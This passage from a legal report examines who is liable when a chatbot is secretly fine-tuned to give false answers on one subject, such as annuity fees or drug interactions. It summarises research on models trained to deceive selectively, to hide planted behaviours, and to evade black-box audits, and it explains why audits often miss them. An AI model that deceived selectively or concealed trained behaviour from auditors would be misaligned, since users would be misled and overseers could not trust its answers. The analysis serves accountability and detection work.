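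Components can be intangible, so a chatbot's base model would probably count as one. An injured user can claim against both the maker of a defective component and the company that built it into the product, and each is liable for the full amount. If the falsehood came from fine-tuning and the base model was not defective, the base model's provider has a good defence.

Someone who substantially modifies a product already on the market, outside the original manufacturer's control, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, the directive requires two things:

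- the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee
- the change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

This test suits selective deception far better than the AI Act's computing threshold, because a few hundred false examples can make a medical chatbot dangerous with little computing. A fine-tuner might argue that the original manufacturer foresaw fine-tuning, but the user could reply that foreseeing customisation in general does not mean foreseeing false drug advice.

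The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a doctored model would normally be exempt, as would a non-profit repository that stores it. But a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the defect. A supplier loses the exemption by charging for the software or by demanding personal data for most purposes other than security or compatibility.

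The company could not reduce what it owes the user by blaming the stranger who planted the falsehood, but it could owe less to the extent that the user was careless. Its terms of service could not cap the amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user may be able to claim against the chatbot's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A platform that presents someone else's chatbot as its own can also be liable if it does not promptly identify a responsible company in the EU.

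### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured user has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She will rarely have access to the training data, so a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The company may also have to create documents, for example by compiling its scattered test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to trade secrets.

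The directive also lets a court presume facts that the user cannot fully prove:

| What the user shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | The assistant was defective |
| The assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The assistant was defective |
| The assistant obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The assistant was defective |
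| The assistant was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one was written with AI in mind. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a user can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

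The medicines user may not need much help. If the assistant repeatedly says that a documented dangerous combination is safe, transcripts and a drug reference book should be enough to prove the defect. Causation could be harder to prove if she was already ill or if her doctor had approved the combination.

### What the directive compensates

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. The medicines user could recover her hospital bills and lost wages, and could claim for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

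The saver's $40,000 loss falls outside these categories because it is purely economic. The directive therefore does not make the company liable for it, however clearly she can prove that the company designed the falsehood. In American product law, the economic-loss rule usually blocks such claims too. But the directive does not affect her other rights, so she can still bring a claim under national consumer law, contract law or the general law of fault.

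### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims and was not limited to the Product Liability Directive's types of damage, so it could have helped claimants recover pure economic loss where national law allowed compensation for it.

The proposal's two main provisions would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm, and sometimes presume that a company's fault led to the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output and prove that the output caused the damage.

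In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. Critics had argued that the law was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal, but the Commission completed it that October.

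The proposal would probably have helped the saver less than its name suggests. Her assistant is probably not high-risk, so she would not have had the new right to evidence. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if a court found it excessively difficult to prove that the company's fault had led to the false answer. Her claim now depends on national rules, which differ. Germany's general fault-based law usually does not compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness, though it does compensate some intentional harm. The separate German right to damages for unfair commercial practices also covers negligence.

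## Proving that the deception was selective and deliberate

When the savings assistant states a false fee, the user cannot tell from the answer whether someone trained it to do so. A false price can break Section 5 of the FTC Act or EU consumer law whatever caused it. But fraud requires knowledge or recklessness, a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, and the European Commission may excuse a hallucination under the AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques. Many states also require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not.

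Testing the chatbot can show that its errors are concentrated on one subject, but a claimant will usually need the company's records to prove that someone caused them deliberately.

### How a good average hides a bad subject

Suppose 2% of the questions people ask the savings assistant concern the annuity. Suppose also that it misleads as often as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did in the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, which was 64.72% of the time on the falsified subject and 2.98% elsewhere. Its overall error rate is

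(0.02 × 64.72%) + (0.98 × 2.98%) ≈ 1.29% + 2.92% ≈ 4.2%

The company could truthfully report nearly 96% accuracy. Without the deception the figure would be about 97%, so the false fee barely affects the average.

A random test of 500 questions would include only about 10 on the annuity.

| Subject | Questions | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annuity | 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| Everything else | 490 | 14.6 | 3% |
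| Total | 500 | 21.1 | 4.2% |

The total number of errors is only weak evidence of a problem, because an honest assistant with a 2.98% error rate on every subject would average 15 errors and would make 21 or more in about 8% of such tests by chance. Sorting the answers by subject shows the problem clearly. If the true error rate on the annuity were 2.98%, the chance of six or more errors in ten questions would be less than one in seven million.

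That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which is often untrue of chatbots. A model that learned from an old price list may give the same wrong fee ten times, and all ten errors then have a single cause. The result rules out chance as the explanation, but the errors could still be due to carelessness.

A claimant can also go wrong by choosing the subject after seeing the results. If the 500 questions were divided equally among 50 subjects, an honest assistant that errs 2.98% of the time on every subject would still have about an 82% chance of getting two or more of the ten questions wrong on at least one subject, an error rate of 20% or higher. The claimant should name the suspect subject in advance or confirm the pattern with a fresh set of questions.

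Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a federal judge deciding whether a jury should hear an expert can consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it gives wrong results. The company's lawyers would raise both points.

### Comparison with the unmodified model

Like the Stuttgart researchers, a claimant can check whether the unmodified base model answers the same question correctly. If the base model warns that two drugs are dangerous together, and the medicines assistant built on it calls them safe, the error probably entered after the provider released the base model. Testing the assistant's components separately can narrow down the source.

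| What the claimant tests | What a false answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | The error may predate the deployer's changes |
| Base model with the deployer's instructions and documents | If the base model alone was right, the instructions or documents are the likely source |
| Fine-tuned model without those instructions and documents | If the base model alone was right, the fine-tuning is the likely source |

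The last two tests need the deployer's cooperation or a court order. Even the first test may become impossible, because companies withdraw old models. Google shut down its Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025, so outsiders can no longer repeat the Stuttgart comparison on them.

The comparison with the base model is less useful for the savings assistant, because that model may never have been trained on information about the annuity's fee. The claimant could instead compare the assistant with its earlier versions, or its answers about this annuity with its answers about rival ones.

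Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated the search for differences in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected answers from original and fine-tuned models to 1,000 ordinary user prompts and had software describe how the answers differed. The software detected that one model gave risky financial advice, although a separate check found such advice in answers to only 3.4% of the prompts. It missed another model's trained assumption that the user was a woman, because few ordinary prompts brought that assumption out. The researchers say such methods need more testing before anyone relies on them alone for a safety audit.

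The financial model's answers had also shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68. A side effect like that can show that someone altered a model, but it provides little evidence of their reason.

### Uneven accuracy without any design

A chatbot can be much worse on one subject than on others without anyone intending it. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions drawn from popular Google searches. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. The two measures are worded differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

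A high error rate on one subject can't prove by itself that a chatbot was designed to mislead. Claude gave incorrect or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth, but nothing in these results suggests that anyone set out to mislead voters. The errors could arise because voting rules differ between states, deadlines change between elections, and old web pages stay online. Yet Claude's rate is not far below the 45% that Gemini 1.5 Flash reached on its falsified subjects after researchers had trained it to mislead.

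The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Someone who saw only the Spanish results might suspect a policy of withholding information from Spanish speakers.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to part of the method because some of the testing used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results. The savings assistant's deployer would make the same objection, so a claimant should test the public version as a customer would use it and save dated transcripts.

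The direction of the errors is better evidence of design than their number. If an assistant were equally likely to overstate and understate a fee, the chance that 20 independent errors would all be too low would be about one in a million. But there may still be an innocent explanation, because if the annuity's fee has risen, an assistant trained on an old price list will always quote too little. The claimant should therefore check whether the company ever charged the false figure. If the company never charged 1%, and the assistant quotes 1% for this annuity while giving correct fees for all its rivals, an outdated price list can't explain the error.

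### How often auditors find planted behaviour

Several research teams have trained hidden behaviours into models and measured how often an auditor could find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, a second AI system that wrote varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

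Constant flattery was easy to spot because it appeared in ordinary answers, but a bias confined to one subject could be much harder to find. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this bias in only one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 15 of 16 when it had the best tools.

The user who bought the annuity has an advantage over these investigators because she already knows which subject to test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. A fixed set of questioning techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician it was. Even then, the techniques succeeded 0 to 17% of the time, depending on the technique and model.

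The models showed the trained behaviour in about 70% of conversations that met the right conditions. This suggests that a claimant should recreate the original conversation as closely as possible and spend little effort asking the chatbot whether it is biased. The researchers also substituted other politicians' names. When the auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, they saw the behaviour in 18% of responses for the favoured politician and 4 to 8% for the others. A claimant could run a similar test by asking the savings assistant identical questions about rival annuities.

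Access to the training data can help much more than further questioning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. The harmful models would comply with dangerous requests, so the study bears on selective deception only by analogy. The table shows the share of harmful models the auditor detected when the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of the harmless ones.

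| What the auditor could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| Training data alone | 23.1% |
| Training data, both models and all other tools | 56.2% |

An auditor that read a few entries of the training data could easily miss harmful examples when they made up only 1% of it, but it did better with a summary of the whole set. A claimant should ask for all the training data, because a sample might contain none of the false examples.

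Even a 1% false-alarm rate can mislead a court. Suppose one chatbot in 100 has a planted falsehood, and an auditor with the 56.2% detection rate tests 10,000 chatbots. The auditor would correctly flag about 56 of the 100 altered chatbots and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 36% of the flagged chatbots would actually be altered. A flag is much more likely to be correct when the claimant already has transcripts of repeated false answers, but she would still want the training examples themselves.

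None of these studies planted a false price or a false drug interaction. The AI investigators in *AuditBench* and the fine-tuning study ran on Claude models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### The records to ask for

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, a process called discovery. It usually starts too late to help with the complaint. A federal fraud complaint must describe the false statements in detail, though it can allege the company's knowledge in general terms, so the claimant needs her own transcripts and tests before she sees any internal records. The FTC and state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, and an EU court can order disclosure in a product-liability claim once the claim is plausible.

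| Party | Records to seek | How long they are likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Chat logs, system prompts, version history, test results, complaints, messages to the fine-tuner | As long as company policy or industry rules require |
| Fine-tuner | Training examples and their earlier drafts, the client's instructions, saved versions of the model | Often only until the project ends, unless the contract says otherwise |
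| Base-model provider | The original model, uploaded training files, records of each fine-tuning job | Training files often until the customer deletes them; logs perhaps 30 days |
| Host | The uploader's account details, upload dates, earlier versions of the files | Varies; the uploader may be able to delete the files |

No general US law requires companies to keep chatbot conversations for a set period. OpenAI's standard policy for business customers who use its models through its developer interface has been to delete most inputs and outputs after 30 days. Some industries have stricter rules. If the financial company is a securities broker selling variable annuities, federal rules would probably require it to keep customer communications for at least three years.

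A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records. The claimant should therefore write to the deployer early and name the items she wants kept, including old versions of the model, which a company might not consider documents.

Courts have ordered preservation and disclosure on a large scale. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing copyright suits by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Full logs from the savings assistant would let an expert count every answer about the fee and find the day the errors began. If the assistant quoted 3% until a new version went live and 1% from then on, the list of changes in that version would be the obvious place to look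 for the cause.

If a chatbot's deployer carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal court can take steps to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to the deployer only if the deployer meant to deprive the other side of them. The deployer may withhold tests that its lawyers commissioned to prepare for the case, and it can ask the court to restrict who sees its trade secrets.

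Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect, because allowing this could discourage repairs. If the company corrects the fee after a complaint, the correction is therefore poor evidence of fault. The claimant can still use the earlier training file and messages from before the correction that show what employees knew.

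### From an employee's change to the company's knowledge

If the version history shows that an analyst changed the fee in the training data from 3% to 1%, the claimant must still connect the analyst's knowledge to the company. An employee's knowledge normally counts as the company's, but courts make an exception for an employee who acts against the employer's interests. A company might rely on this exception by blaming a rogue employee. xAI blamed one for one of the changes to Grok's instructions.

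The exception is narrow in some states. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court limited it to agents who have totally abandoned the company's interests. If an analyst understated the fee to earn a bonus, she also brought the company sales, so the exception would probably not apply. It would be more likely to apply if she had sabotaged the assistant to embarrass her employer.

A company may still be responsible for a change made by a contractor, because a contractor can be the company's agent even if the contract calls it independent. The claimant would look for the written instructions, the invoices and any report that came with the finished model. An email asking the contractor to "use the lower fee" could prove that the company ordered the change.

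A careful executive might avoid putting anything in writing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that someone can be treated as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Failing to test the assistant would not be enough. But if a manager hears from several customers that the assistant quotes too low a fee, and then cancels a planned test of its fee answers, a claimant could argue that the manager deliberately avoided confirming the error.

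Cases are hardest when no single employee knew both the true fee and the assistant's answers. The court in *Southland Securities* refused to combine employees' knowledge, but other courts have been more flexible. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), a securities-fraud case, another appeals court said that some false statements are so dramatic that senior officials must have known they were false. Its hypothetical example was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none.

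The savings assistant doesn't fit that example perfectly, because executives approve a public announcement but not each answer a chatbot gives. The argument would be stronger if the false fee also appeared in a script or test report that managers had approved.

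## How responsibility divides among fine-tuner, host, base-model provider and deployer

A user who can prove that someone planted the false fee in the savings assistant still has to find a party that is liable and can pay. The deployer is the obvious one, because it offered the assistant to the public and usually has a known address and some assets. Three US doctrines can extend liability to other parties: the FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory, the product-liability rule for component makers, and aiding and abetting. All three are difficult to apply to a company that released a model and never learned what other people did with it.

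### Means and instrumentalities

The FTC can hold a company responsible for giving someone else the means to deceive consumers. The theory comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold retailers clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court still held it responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

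In 2024 the FTC tried to extend this theory to a generative AI tool. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted product reviews. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the allegation that these reviews "would almost certainly be false" for the users who posted them. The tool added specific details that users had not supplied, and 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. The FTC also alleged that the review function had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for writing reviews.

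Two commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had not identified any published review generated by Rytr. He wrote that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft, and that the majority's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. Melissa Holyoak added that Rytr let users compare up to three versions of each draft, which made little sense if the company expected them to post the text unread.

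Ferguson later became chairman, and on December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. The agency was carrying out the administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders that might burden innovation. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC appears to have set aside an order on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades.

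The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* narrows the theory but does not abandon it. A supplier can still be liable in at least three situations:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The number of draft reviews was the strongest evidence against Rytr, because few honest reviewers would need 10,000. In 2025 the FTC responded that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using the reviews unlawfully. A better-drafted complaint might have made that allegation. A future commission could return to the theory, because no court ruled on it.

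A contractor that trains the false fee into the savings assistant is much closer to the traditional cases than Rytr was. In *Regina Corp. v. FTC* (1963), a supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which the retailers repeated to their customers. A false fee hidden in a model reaches savers in a similar way. The contractor might argue that the model is not inherently deceptive because it is accurate about nearly everything else. That argument would not help a contractor that knew the financial company would offer the model to savers.

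The provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, fits none of the three situations if it never learns of the fine-tuning. The provider made no claims about the annuity, and its model has many legitimate uses.

A base-model provider's position could change if it knew about the deception. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a company licensed its trademark to a clock seller, knew the seller was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing. An appeals court held the company liable. A provider that learned about the doctored savings model and kept running it on its own servers would be in a similar position. But a provider that had released the weights could not retrieve the copies, so it is less clear what it would have to do.

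Only the FTC can use this theory, so the saver cannot sue under it herself. Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, writes that the theory imposes direct liability and requires active participation and knowledge, and that the FTC cannot pursue mere helpers under Section 5. But Ferguson notes that courts have sometimes described suppliers in these cases as aiders and abettors, which makes the boundary less clear than Lekas suggests.

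### The component-maker rule

Product liability has its own rule for companies that supply parts. It appears in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which has nothing to do with Section 5 of the FTC Act. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, sets out the two ways in which a component seller can be liable for injury or property damage:

- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
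- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), a driver was hurt when his garbage truck rolled over, and the truck's manufacturer tried to pass some of the cost to the seat's maker. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim because the manufacturer had designed the truck and chosen the seat, and nobody had shown that the seat itself was defective. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metalworking company built a tank to a customer's specifications, and the customer installed it without safety devices. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the metalworking company did not have to add the devices or warn the people who used the finished system.

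This rule is relevant to the medicines assistant but not to the savings assistant, whose user lost only money. The injured user could argue that the base model was defective because a stranger could so easily train it to state a falsehood, but base models are useful because they can learn from new examples, and a court that called this a defect would have to find almost every model on the market defective. An open-weights provider that never hears about the fine-tuning also cannot have participated in it.

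Under the Restatement's comments, a component seller participates substantially if it designs the component for a particular use in the finished product or helps modify the product to accommodate the component. A provider whose engineers helped prepare the medicines company's training examples could therefore be liable. It is unclear whether an automated service that fine-tunes a model on whatever a customer uploads participates substantially.

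Supporters of the rule say that suppliers would otherwise need expertise in every product their customers make, and would have to raise prices to pay for it. Opponents reply that the rule can leave an injured person with a claim only against a bankrupt manufacturer, and that it rewards suppliers for not asking questions. According to the Florida Bar Journal article, however, a supplier may still be liable if it knows much more about the danger than its customer does. That exception could matter for AI because a base-model provider often understands the risks of fine-tuning better than a small business does, although the provider still knows nothing about the false statement concerning this drug.

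A host might count as a seller, though it is not usually a component maker. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a "seller" of other companies' products when it controlled the transaction and delivery but did not own the goods. A California appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Bolger v. Amazon.com*. A repository that gives away model files is even less like a seller than Amazon, but giving something away does not guarantee immunity. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that exempting open-source developers would revive the discredited idea that charities are not liable for injuries they cause.

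### Aiding and abetting

Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who helps another person commit a wrong is liable if she knows that the conduct breaches a duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a man who had surprised him. A federal appeals court held the burglar's partner liable for the death, although she was not there and knew of no plan to kill. She had kept the accounts and handled the proceeds of what she must have known was a criminal business.

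In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court limited when companies are liable for their users' wrongdoing. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no particular connection to the attack. The case arose under a federal antiterrorism law, but the Court relied on common-law principles that would also help a model repository or a provider of open weights.

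Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* treats *Garcia* as a warning to cloud companies and model developers generally. In that case, claims against Google survived because of its allegedly close involvement with Character.AI. But after *Taamneh*, a supplier that rents out standard computing power without knowing about a fraud seems fairly safe.

Unlike the component-maker rule, aiding and abetting can cover purely financial losses, so it is the saver's best claim against a contractor that knowingly carried out the financial company's order. States differ on whether they allow such claims, and Texas's supreme court said in 2017 that it had not decided whether Texas recognises them.

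### How contracts shift the loss

Companies in the supply chain use contracts to decide among themselves who bears a loss. Meta's Llama 3 licence shows the usual methods. It requires users to follow a policy that bans fraud and intentional deception, supplies the models "as is", and excludes Meta's liability for most losses. It also requires users to indemnify Meta, which means covering claims that other people bring against Meta because of how those users employed the models. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, also disclaims most liability but has no usage policy.

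If someone secretly trains a model to lie, the base-model provider's usage policy gives the provider grounds to end the licence. The policy is also useful evidence that the provider did not encourage the fraud, although it cannot prevent such training.

None of these terms binds the saver, because a contract generally binds only its parties and she never agreed to the model's licence. If she has a valid claim against the base-model provider, a disclaimer that the deployer accepted cannot defeat it. The deployer's terms of service may bind her, but only within limits. A seller typically cannot make a consumer waive strict liability as a condition of purchase, though businesses can often waive product-liability claims by contract, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Parties to a Products Liability Action*.

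An indemnity determines who finally bears the loss, but it doesn't reduce what the deployer owes the people harmed. Suppose 100 savers each lose $40,000 and the deployer owes them $4 million. If a solvent contractor has promised to cover such claims in full, the contractor bears the loss. If the contract caps the contractor's liability at its $50,000 fee, the deployer bears $3.95 million, unless a court refuses to enforce the cap because the contractor committed fraud. If the contractor is bankrupt, its promise may be worth very little.

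### If the deployer orders the deception

If a manager at the financial company tells a contractor to train the savings assistant on data that gives the fee as 1%, knowing the true fee is 3%, the company is liable for fraud. It has also violated Section 5, state consumer law and, if it serves Europeans, EU consumer law. The EU AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques probably applies too.

The manager can be personally liable for her own fraud. Executives may also be liable, because the FTC can hold an officer liable for a company's violation if the officer had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had authority to control it. A contractor is liable for aiding the fraud if it knew the fee was false, even though it was following a client's instructions, but not if it reasonably trusted the price list. The base-model provider and the host are not liable under any of these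 rules because they knew nothing about the fraud.

The saver's compensation will probably have to come from the company's own assets, because liability insurance generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing and California law prohibits insurers from covering it. If the assistant was acting as a sales agent for the affiliate that sold the annuity, the saver may also be able to cancel the annuity and get her money back from the affiliate.

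### If a contractor inserts it secretly

Suppose the contractor earns a bonus when annuity sales rise, so it understates the annuity's fee in the training examples without telling its client. The contractor has committed fraud, because it expected savers to receive the false figure and rely on it.

The financial company is still liable under Section 5 and EU consumer law, and probably for negligent misrepresentation if it never tested the assistant's answers about the annuity. It is liable for fraud only if the contractor was acting as its agent. The FTC would have difficulty getting refunds without proof of dishonesty.

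The financial company's contracts and invoices identify the contractor, but the contractor may be based abroad or be a small firm with few assets. Most savers would sue the financial company and leave it to pursue the contractor.

### If a stranger publishes the altered model

Suppose instead that an anonymous person uploads a model trained to understate the fee, and the financial company adopts it in good faith. The uploader may have committed fraud, but the saver first has to identify them. She can ask a court to order the repository to disclose the uploader's account details. Many courts require some evidence for the claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker, and the details may include only a disposable email address.

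The base-model provider and the host both have good defences. The provider knew nothing of the falsehood. Section 230 probably protects the host in the United States, and the EU's hosting exemption protects it until it learns of the falsehood. The deployer is more exposed, because it has violated Section 5 of the FTC Act and EU consumer law despite acting in good faith. However, the saver can recover compensation from it in negligence only if it was careless.

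The amount the saver can collect from the deployer can also depend on how a state divides fault. Suppose a jury holds the stranger 75% responsible for the $40,000 loss and the deployer 25%. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $40,000 from the deployer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she can collect $10,000 from the deployer and must seek the rest from the stranger. Florida generally limits defendants to their own shares in negligence cases, but in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) its supreme court refused to let a negligent store reduce its share by blaming a gunman who had shot a customer in the car park. The saver could argue that a careless deployer should not be able to reduce its share by blaming a fraudster either.

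A user misled about a fee may recover nothing if the deployer tested carefully and the chatbot misstated the fee only in unusual conversations. The user's best remaining claim would be under a state statute, such as Pennsylvania's, where liability does not depend on what the company knew.

### If an employee changes the instructions

In the last version, an employee adds an unapproved line to the system prompt telling the assistant to quote 1%. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This can include acts the employer has forbidden, as long as the employee was at least partly trying to serve the business, as an employee who wanted to increase sales would be.

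An employee who changed the assistant's instructions to harm the company would probably be acting outside the scope of employment, but the company could still be liable because the assistant speaks in its name. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people working for a standards body used its letterhead to suggest that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the body liable under antitrust law because the writers had appeared to act with its authority, even though it had neither approved the letter nor benefited from it. A misled user could also argue that the company was negligent to let one person change the instructions without review. xAI's explanation that an employee acting alone had altered Grok's instructions would therefore not have been a complete defence to such a claim.

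The employee is personally liable for fraud but is unlikely to have $4 million. The company is easy to find, and its insurer is more likely to pay than if management had ordered the lie. The evidence should also be easier to obtain, provided the company records who edits the prompt.

### The four roles compared

The table assumes an outside fine-tuner knowingly planted the falsehood and the deployer, host and base-model provider did not know about it. "Settled" means the rule clearly covers that party, even if no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. "Arguable" means a claim is plausible but uncertain, and "gap" means the party is probably not liable. The product-liability rows are about the medicines assistant, and the other rows are about the savings assistant.

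| Route | Fine-tuner | Host | Base-model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Arguable | Gap | Gap | Settled |
| State consumer statutes | Arguable | Gap | Gap | Settled in some states |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Arguable | Gap | Gap | Arguable; depends on testing |
| Fraud | Settled | Gap | Gap | Gap, unless the fine-tuner was its agent |
| US product liability | Arguable | Gap | Gap | Arguable |
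| EU AI Act ban on deceptive techniques | Usually a gap | Gap | Gap | Arguable |
| EU consumer law | Arguable for a contractor; gap for a hobbyist | Gap; arguable after notice | Gap | Settled |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Arguable; gap for a hobbyist | Usually a gap | Gap | Arguable |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the economic-loss rule would not stop the saver from claiming her $40,000.

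Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the system or made a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, use, function or design in a way the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. Having a chatbot fine-tuned to misstate an annuity's fee probably qualifies, because the bill counts fine-tuning and the choice of training data as part of design. The deployer might argue that developers who release open weights anticipate every kind of fine-tuning, but few anticipate that someone will deliberately train a model to give false information about one annuity.

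The bill would also help when a stranger has altered the model. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or beyond reach for another reason, the deployer would be liable to the same extent as the developer and could then try to recover the money from it. Small businesses could object that they would be paying for a fraud they did not commit. The best reply is that they chose the model and can refuse one from an unknown source, while the saver could do neither.

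One provision could undermine this protection by requiring a court to dismiss an innocent deployer if "the developer" is a solvent party to the case. The deployer might name the base-model provider as the developer, and the provider would then argue that the stranger's change was the sole cause of the harm. If both arguments succeeded, the saver would have nobody to sue. Congress could avoid this by specifying that the developer must be the one responsible for the defect.

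The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. According to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the bill would encourage companies to design AI systems safely instead of rushing them to market. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises a fairness concern, because the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk still lists the bill as introduced, and it does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

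Other proposals from autumn 2026 seem less useful to the saver. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on harm caused by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, the draft could remove some claims and add others.

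Courts could also fill part of the gap without new legislation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending negligence to financial losses when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. An example would be a chatbot that lies about a price to make a sale.

### Duties on model repositories

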